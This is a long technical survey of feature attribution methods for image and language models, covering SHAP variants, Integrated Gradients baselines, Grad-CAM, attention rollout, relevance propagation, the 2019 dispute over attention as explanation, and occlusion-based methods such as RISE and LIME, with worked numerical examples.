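The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP can change which inputs get credit. Suppose a model's score is x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the score is 1 and the average score is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs. Interventional SHAP gives all of it to x1. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because x1 must be 1 whenever x2 is 1. Conditional SHAP therefore credits an input the model never uses, which makes sense when asking what can be inferred from the data, but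 not when asking how the model works.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels and words are not. It recommends that researchers report choices like this one alongside every heat map or ranking.

### Why the two models tie

For two inputs and a baseline score of 0, the Shapley formula splits the score into what each input contributes alone and an interaction. The interaction is the score for both inputs minus the scores for each alone. In the "either" model, each input contributes 1 alone and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the inputs are redundant. In the "both" model, each contributes 0 alone and the interaction is 1, so they work only together. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved,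 so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the "either" model and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the "both" model.

The simplest remedy is to report the interactions separately. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which do this for groups of up to n inputs. A score of −1 or 1 for the pair would distinguish the two models. But an image with 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs, and people can't read a heat map of pairs.

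### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved that methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting what would happen if the input changed. People often use attributions to make such predictions. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a slightly higher income would help, but the score alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

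Two models with a single input can get the same attribution even though they respond in opposite ways to a small change in that input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x be 1. Model A's score is x, so it rises from 0 to 1. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models, since that is the difference between their scores at the baseline and at the input. But near x = 1, a small increase in x raises model A's score and lowers model B's.

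Suppose someone tries to tell from the attribution alone whether the score is rising at x = 1. The attributions are identical, so any rule must answer "rising" with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, so its average accuracy over the two models is one half whatever p is, the same as a coin toss.

Linearity extends this to many inputs. If a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

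The theorem needs two further assumptions. The baseline, or some of the data used as a baseline, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must also include models that behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Piecewise linear functions are enough, so ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition.

This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on networks trained on eight datasets. They used the methods to answer questions such as how a model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious feature such as a watermark, and what a person could change to get a different decision. The methods' performance was often close to random guessing.

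They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can raise the income in the application and run the model again. To test whether a classifier relies on watermarks, they can add and remove watermarks in many photographs and compare the class scores. This may take about 20,000 evaluations of the model, far more than Integrated Gradients needs, but it measures what the person wanted to know.

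Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar view by comparing attributions to statistics such as the p-value. A p-value is useful because statisticians know which question it answers, though people still often misread it. Attribution methods are all said to measure which features are important, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. This seems right, and the two small models show that the problem arises even with two inputs and no noise.

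Attribution can also fail when two features carry nearly the same information, because equally accurate models may differ in which one they rely on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect what each model relies on, stay the same across models, and put every pair in order. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking more stable but doesn't break ties between features.

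### Defences and repairs

Shapley values can still be reliable for questions that suit them. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied scientists' practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and dropping features with small averages. They first constructed a case where this fails. The data points lie on a ring, and a feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point even though the model's output depends on the feature. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where its outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

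They fix this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. They proved that a small average then justifies dropping the feature, even if Kernel SHAP estimates the true Shapley values poorly. This works well for a table of measurements, but for photographs it would mean shuffling every pixel separately across the dataset, and the guarantee would cover mostly images that look like noise.

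In response to the impossibility result, *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the quantity it divides to the variance of the model's output under small random changes to the input. In the "either" model at (1, 1), small changes have no effect, so both inputs get zero. In the "both" model, random changes with a variance of 0.01 give each input a score of size 0.01. VARSHAP therefore separates the two models, as a plain gradient does. However, its score for an input to a linear model depends on the square of the input's weight, so it can't show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

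Earlier work had given examples of misleading SHAP scores for classifiers, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives similar examples for models that predict numbers. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces such failures to v(S), the score given to each subset, rather than to Shapley's way of averaging. It proposes replacements for v(S) with stronger guarantees.

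### How the baseline changes the answer

With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients no longer gives the "either" and "both" models the same attributions. The "either" model already has a score of 1 at the new baseline, so there is no change in score to divide and both inputs get zero. The "both" model has a score of 0 there, so its inputs still get 0.5 each. The models tied before because the original baseline was too far from the input to separate them, but for a real network nobody knows in advance which baseline would be close enough.

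With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every black pixel a score of zero, as gradient times input does. Suppose a pixel in a black ball is evidence for "ball", and the class score falls by 1 as that pixel goes from black (0) to white (1). The pixel gets a score of 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey one and 1 with a white one. But a white baseline gives every white pixel a score of zero.

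The baseline can instead be a blurred copy of the photograph, random noise, or an average over many training images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that each involves a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. For instance, blurring barely changes a large patch of even colour, so the patch gets little credit when the baseline is a blurred copy.

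Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is close to zero. A low score isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If this picture were the baseline, attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the hidden alterations.

### Baselines for text

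Text has no equivalent of a black image, so researchers have tried several embeddings as baselines: all zeros, the average over the vocabulary, the padding token that fills out short texts, the token for unknown words, and the mask token. Bastings and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients in eight configurations, combining two baselines, two step counts, and two choices of output.

Integrated Gradients makes it easier to choose how to combine the scores for an embedding's numbers into one score per token. Adding them preserves the total, while taking their norm would not. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) adds them for each word.

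For models such as BERT that learned to fill in masked words, the mask token is the strongest candidate for a baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on texts that repeated a single token. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding, so only the mask came close to the recommended zero. With one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was a neutral baseline for a very short text.

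The reason for the mask's advantage is less certain. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) agree that the mask is better because the model learned to treat it as a stand-in for any word, but they disagree about why padding is worse. The first suggests that training changes padding's embedding, while the second says that training leaves it unchanged, so it may happen to be close to some words and far from others.

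Most current chatbots run on autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and usually never see a mask in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask for a model trained with one. It points out that zeros and padding are unfamiliar to autoregressive models, which never learned to treat them as missing information.

A zero baseline can distort the whole attribution. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that in a language model, gradients were very large near the start of the path from this baseline, where the embeddings resemble nothing from training. These gradients dominated the average, so tokens early in the text got far too much credit and the decisive word, "Columbia", no longer stood out. However, *GrAInS* (2025) compared Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad for choosing which tokens to use in steering a model's behaviour,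 and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable for both language models and vision-language models. Integrated Gradients with a poor baseline may still be better than a gradient method without one, but its token scores need checking.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a special token as an arbitrary baseline. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its average probability across all vocabulary tokens that could fill one position in the prompt. The average gives more weight to tokens the model considers likely in that position. If the response has probability 0.6 with the actual token and 0.15 on average, the score is log(0.6/0.15), or about 1.4. However, the scores for different tokens don't add up to a total, and the exact average requires computing the response's probability with every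 token in the vocabulary.

### Grouping pixels and tokens

A single pixel rarely matters, so researchers often group pixels into regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and treat each region as one input. Fifteen regions have 32,768 subsets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee describe a common way to remove a region by replacing it with the average of its neighbours.

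Integrated Gradients needs little enough computation to score every pixel, but grouping the pixels into regions afterwards can still help. According to *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), XRAI adds up the scores within each region, which reduces the effect of stray pixels with extreme values. The paper's own method reduces noise by changing the path so that the least important pixels move away from the baseline first.

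For text, grouping starts with joining the pieces of a split word, since a score for half a name is hard to interpret. With Integrated Gradients, a word's score is the sum of the scores for its pieces. In a long document, sentences or paragraphs may be the only units few enough that Shapley values can be computed and a reader can take in the scores.

With Shapley values, grouping tokens into words before the computation can also change the scores of other words. Suppose a model's score is 1 if the words "Eastwood" and "brilliant" are both present and 0 otherwise, and the tokenizer splits the name into "East" and "wood". Each of the three tokens gets 1/3, so the name gets 2/3 in total and "brilliant" gets 1/3. If the name is instead treated as one input, each word gets 1/2, so the score for "brilliant" rises even though the model and the sentence haven't changed.

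## Maps read from activations, attention and relevance

Superpixels and whole words are groupings that a person imposes on the input. A network also forms its own coarser units as it processes an image or text, and computes numbers for them. Several methods build maps from these internal numbers instead of working back to individual pixels or embeddings.

### Class Activation Mapping and Grad-CAM

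A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one pattern appears at each position. By the last convolutional layer, each grid is small, often 14 by 14, and its pattern may be as specific as an animal's head.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with only two steps after that layer. The network averages each channel over the grid, and the class score is a weighted sum of the averages. The weighted sum can also come first, separately at each position, which gives a map:

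M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k × f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the value of channel k at one position, and w_k is that channel's weight in the score for class c. This method is called Class Activation Mapping (CAM). The cells of the map add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor, so CAM is complete relative to a baseline where the last layer is all zeros.

Most networks have more layers between the last channels and the score. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Their best network located objects in the ILSVRC contest data with an error rate of 37.1%, or 42.9% without some hand-made rules for choosing boxes. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues had an error rate of 46.4%.

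Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of the learned weights:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A_k)

A_k is channel k, y_c is the class score and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network and keep the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the slope of the class score for every cell of every channel, and average the slopes within each channel to get its weight.
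3. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Replace negative numbers with zero (the ReLU) and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In an example with a 2-by-2 grid and two channels, the slopes for "dog" in channel 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Those in channel 2 are −0.8, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, which average −0.5. For "cat", the averages are −0.25 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2.

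| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Dog" sum | "Dog" map | "Cat" sum | "Cat" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Grad-CAM is class-specific because it weights the same channels differently for each label. Here, the "dog" map highlights the top left and the "cat" map highlights the bottom right.

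A Grad-CAM map is coarse because its grid is small. A 14-by-14 map has 196 numbers, so over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels each number covers 256 pixels. The soft edges and rounded blobs come from enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation, so they are not evidence about the network. For example, halfway between the centres of the top two cells, the "dog" map has the value 1.25, the average of 2 and 0.5.

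The other steps lose information too. The "dog" sums add up to 0.5 before the ReLU and 2.5 after it, so the map is no longer complete. The ReLU removes the evidence against "dog" in the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues kept it because maps without it sometimes highlighted other objects. Averaging the slopes can also cancel out a channel's contribution. If a channel is active only in a cell with a slope of 1, but another cell has a slope of −1 and the rest have 0, the channel's weight is zero. LayerCAM, a later variant, avoids this by giving each position its own weight. Finally, a cell in a late layer depends on a region of the photograph larger than the square beneath it, so the pixels in a bright square may not have mattered.

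To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between the maps and these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak, so its maps don't reliably show which parts of an image are necessary for the class score.

The maps can still point to a problem that can be confirmed in another way. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

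### Attention weights and rollout

A transformer processes a list of tokens rather than a grid of channels. A vision transformer makes its tokens by cutting the image into square patches. Any method that gives each token one score therefore works for both text and images. Word scores are displayed on the text, and patch scores are arranged in a grid and enlarged, as in Grad-CAM.

The obvious candidates for these scores are attention weights. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others:

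λ_i = softmax(q·k_i / √d), output = Σ_i λ_i v_i

The query q comes from the collecting token, while the key k_i and the value v_i come from token i. The number of entries in the query is d. The softmax makes the weights λ_i positive and sum to 1. Classifiers often have an extra classification token whose final state determines the class scores, so an attention map usually shows the weights computed from that token's query.

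A token's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5. The attention map would highlight the first token, even though the second contributes more. After a few layers, the state at each position is also a mixture of many tokens, so a high weight on the position of "key" is partly a weight on other words.

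Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the mixing with a method called attention rollout. A transformer adds each layer's input to its output, through what is called a residual connection, so rollout assumes that half of a token's new state comes from its old state and half from attention:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Attention rollout computes a matrix A = 0.5W + 0.5I for each layer and multiplies these matrices together. W is the layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model has two layers with the same weights, in which the first token's weights are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the second token, and the second token's are 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on itself. The rows of A are then (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the first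 row of A × A is (0.44, 0.56). Rollout therefore attributes 44% of the first token's final state to its own input, compared with a raw attention weight of 20%.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

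The formula for rollout doesn't include the class score, so an image's map for "dog" is always identical to its map for "cat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limit but also notes a strength, which is that rollout stays close to how a transformer routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that the "influence" in a rollout map is influence under rollout's approximation, which leaves out the exact changes in the model's hidden states.

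Chatbots pose another difficulty because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema expected this to bias rollout towards the start of the text. But when *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model with image input, large false highlights appeared at the last two image patches. The bias is harder to correct because it doesn't always run in the same direction.

### Relevance and its conservation rule

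Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's share, called its relevance, goes to the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_j = Σ_i [x_j w_ji / Σ_j′ x_j′ w_j′i] × R_i

Here x_j is the value of input j, w_ji is its weight in unit i, and R_i is the relevance that has already reached unit i. Suppose a unit with relevance 10 has inputs of 3 and 1, with weights of 1 and 2. The inputs contribute 3 and 2, so they receive relevance of 6 and 4. The total is still 10, as the conservation rule requires. If this rule holds at every layer, the scores of the pixels or words add up to the score at the output. LRP is meant to give the same total as Integrated Gradients without averaging over a path.

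Conservation doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs, and the division can depend on how the network is wired. The "either" model, min(1, x1 + x2), can be built as x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). If the constant inside the inner unit takes no share, then at (1, 1) each input gets 1 directly and −0.5 through that unit, for a total of 0.5. The same model can also be built as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the inner unit is now 0, so the constant 1 supplies the whole score and neither input gets anything. LRP therefore violates implementation invariance, which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy.

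Relevance is harder to propagate through transformers, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) explain in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both factors depend on the input. For the product 3 × 2 = 6, the general form of the rule assigns the full 6 to each factor, which makes 12 in total. At residual connections, the rule preserves the total, but the individual shares can become very large. If a layer computes 1,001 − 1,000 = 1, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares so that they add up to the correct total and neither can exceed it.

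They then combine relevance with gradients in each layer:

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

map = Ā_1 × Ā_2 × … × Ā_B

∇A is the slope of the class score with respect to each attention weight, R is that weight's relevance, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. The method is rollout with a class-dependent quantity in place of the attention weights. Suppose the weight on a patch showing a dog's face has a relevance of 0.4 for both labels, but a slope of 0.5 for "dog" and −0.2 for "cat". The weight adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the "dog" map and nothing to the "cat" map, because the product for "cat" is negative.

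Chefer and colleagues applied the same procedure to photographs and text and reported a clear advantage over earlier methods. Some of their tests measured plausibility by comparing the maps with outlines of objects or with passages that people had marked as important. Others removed patches from images, which tests faithfulness more directly. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the same team later extended the method to transformers that take images and text together, where relevance also has to pass between the image and the text.

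The softmax remained a problem for LRP. Its outputs depend on all the attention scores at once, and they aren't zero even when every score is zero, so relevance may have no input to return to. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles it with a first-order Taylor approximation:

R_i = x_i × (R′_i − s_i × Σ_j R′_j)

The x_i are the scores going into the softmax, the s_i are the weights coming out, and the R′_i are the relevances of those weights. If two scores are both 2, the weights are 0.5 each. If the weights have relevances of 1 and 0, the scores get relevances of 1 and −1. The total relevance falls from 1 to 0, and the missing relevance belongs to a constant in the approximation.

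Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same softmax rule in their method, LTP. The rule breaks conservation, but they accept this because it keeps the backward pass stable. This seems reasonable. A correct total is a useful check on the arithmetic, but very large scores of opposite sign can also add up to the correct total, as 1,001 and −1,000 do when the total should be 1.

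### Grad-CAM's idea in transformers

CAM's arithmetic also works in a transformer if the patches stay separate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) builds on the fact that an attention layer's output is a sum with one term per patch. In an ordinary vision transformer, those terms are hard to interpret after the first layer because the patches have already exchanged information. The paper's network, HiT, prevents this by letting only the classification token collect information from the patches. Applying the final classifier to each patch's term gives a map whose cells add up to the class score. HiT loses some accuracy, and it has to be trained from scratch, so it can't explain an existing model.

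Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, works on existing language models. It explains the score of the next token, and in each layer it gives an earlier token i the score

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c × λ_i × v_ic)

In Grad-ELLM, the entries of a token's value vector v_i correspond to Grad-CAM's channels, and tokens correspond to grid cells. The weight w_c is the slope of the next token's score with respect to entry c of the attention output. Grad-CAM averages its slopes over the grid, but Grad-ELLM uses a single slope for each entry because a language model predicts the next token from one position. The factor λ_i measures how well token i matches the query from that position.

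Suppose a model is about to write "negative", and the two slopes are 1 and −0.5. The word "dull" has λ = 1 and value vector (2, 1), so its score is 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5. The word "film" has λ = 0.4 and value vector (1, 4), which gives 0.4 × (1 − 2) = −0.4, and the ReLU sets this to 0. A map of attention alone would show "film" at two fifths of the strength of "dull". Grad-ELLM combines such scores over several layers and produces a new map for each word the model writes.

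Huang and Chan compute λ by rescaling the match scores between the query and keys to run from 0 to 1. They don't use the model's attention weights because the softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Rescaling spreads the map over more words, but the token with the poorest match always gets a score of zero, whatever its value vector contributed. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Grad-ELLM did well when they removed the high-scoring words. When they kept those words and removed others, no method was consistently best. The evidence that Grad-ELLM finds necessary words is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds sufficient ones.

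### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already presented attention weights as explanations before transformers became dominant. Most text classifiers at the time had an encoder, typically a bidirectional LSTM, followed by a single attention layer over the encoder's hidden states. In 2019, two groups tested whether the attention weights in such models explained their predictions, and a third group disputed one of the conclusions.

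*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention with two other measures of importance: gradients, and the change in output when a word is left out. For LSTM models, the rank correlation between attention and gradients (where 1 is complete agreement) was about 0.4 on most of the classification datasets and about 0.1 on one that separated posts on hockey and baseball. Simpler models that encoded each word separately had correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 on the same datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM, which spreads information from each word over its neighbours' hidden states.

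They then changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely affected the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, these weights were almost entirely different from the originals. In a review that called a film "a waste of time", the original attention was on "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the model's output was still 0.01, which means strongly negative. They concluded that an attention map can't show that a model made its prediction because of the highlighted words.

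In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the state with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts in four datasets, neither removal changed the decision.

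Next they removed states until the decision changed, first in order of attention and then in order of the gradient for each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

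Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Choosing new weights separately for each text removes that link and doesn't show that any real model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

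The second objection is easy to verify. Suppose the hidden states for "awful" and "dreadful" both have the value −1. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give an output of −1, so alternative weights must exist, and a map that highlights either word correctly identifies a word that was sufficient for that output. Such redundancy would also explain why removing the top state so rarely changed a decision. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace found it hard to shift the attention without changing the output when the model detected diabetes in one dataset of hospital records, usually from a few indicative words.

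Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments. They first froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by less than 0.01, so the attention layer was hardly needed and those datasets couldn't be used to settle the question. They then retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less impressive.

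In the third experiment, they gave the attention weights from an LSTM to a much simpler model that saw each word in isolation. If the weights carried information about which words mattered, they should help this model too. In the fourth, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently from it as possible. They found such models, but the attention in these models differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores with weights from each source.

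| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives in three of the four datasets. That is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because a word can be informative about the label even if this LSTM did not rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves said that the alternative models should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention.

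Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that training a model to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention, so the fourth experiment may have understated how much attention can differ. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce models with different attention. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention agrees better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words, as the encoder explanation predicts.

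Results on large language models have not supported the preference for gradients over attention. Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing tokens with zeros. Each score below is the probability of the right answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus the probability when only those tokens are missing, summarised over different numbers of tokens. Higher scores are better.

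| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Raw attention beat plain gradients on all three tasks, and rollout did worse than random scores on the first. Zeros are an unfamiliar input for these models, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Still, anyone who uses plain gradients instead of attention maps because of the 2019 papers is probably getting worse attributions.

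### Attention in vision-language models

A vision-language model can produce an attention map over a photograph for each word of its answer, but *AnswerMap* (2026) collects several reasons to doubt these maps. In the deep layers, image patches receive very little of the attention, and most goes to text. Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the image's share lands on attention sinks, tokens that draw high weights although they are irrelevant to the text. For example, a patch of empty sky might stay bright in the map whatever the question is.

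Sinks probably arise because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no input is useful. If a sink has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector close to zero, it dominates the map but contributes almost nothing to the answer. Methods that include the value vector or the gradient should be less affected. Consistent with this, *AnswerMap* tested a vision-language model on questions about text in photographs and found that deleting the regions highlighted by a relevancy method from Chefer's team changed correct answers about twice as often as deleting those highlighted by attention.

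A few individual heads highlight the right object, according to another 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, but someone has to find them first, since averaging over all heads obscures them.

Intervention studies go further by changing the attended regions and checking whether the answer changes. Song and colleagues reported in 2026 that the faithfulness of attention varies from one input to the next. Often, no single attended region was necessary. This may be the "either" model again, for example if a photograph shows a shop's name on both the door and the awning. To confirm that attention to the names was faithful, an experiment would have to cover both together or show each one alone.

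## Removing or isolating parts of the input

Covering different parts of a photograph and rerunning the model each time can produce a complete map without attention weights or gradients. This requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for almost any architecture, and sometimes for a closed model behind an API. The scores are also easy to interpret because they come from actual changes to the input. But they depend heavily on what stays visible and what replaces the covered part.

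### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how a classifier's output changed. Their method, occlusion, has three steps:

1. Run the network on the complete photograph and record the probability of the correct label.
2. Cover one part with the square, run the network again and record the new probability.
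3. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part.

The regions where the probability falls most are the most necessary ones. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classification depended most on the wheel, but the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, so a map of that channel alone would have highlighted the wrong part.

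Moving a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels over a 224-by-224 image takes 441 runs of the network, plus one for the complete image. If the square is much smaller than the object, the network may still recognise the object from what remains visible, and then no position lowers the score much.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead hid about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random patterns:

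1. Toss a coin for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid to decide whether it is visible.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the image, and crop it at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which blackens the hidden parts, and record the class probability.
4. Repeat with N masks and combine the results for each pixel.

The score for pixel p is

S(p) ≈ [f(I ⊙ M₁) × M₁(p) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N) × M_N(p)] / (N × average visibility)

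where f(I ⊙ M) is the class probability for the masked image and M(p) is the visibility of the pixel, from 0 to 1. Apart from partly visible pixels, this is just the average class probability over the masks that leave the pixel in view, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. Suppose four masks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. A pixel on the dog's face that is visible under the first two masks scores 0.8, while a pixel on the pavement that is visible under the first and third scores 0.5. The pavement pixel may be irrelevant even though its score isn't zero, so only the differences within a RISE map mean anything.

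Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse grids because switching pixels on and off one by one can disturb a network in the way adversarial examples do, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. They still needed 4,000 runs per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps were noisy even then. One of the clearer maps showed that ResNet50 had found a cow in a picture of sheep because of the one black sheep. RISE also beat occlusion and Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion tests, but those tests probably favour it because they hide and reveal pixels much as RISE does.

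LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, uses random removals too, but fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described it for both images and text:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, or the text into words.
2. Make many altered versions, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out or words left out.
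3. Run the model on every version.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts that are present, with a limit on how many parts may count, and read its coefficients as the scores.

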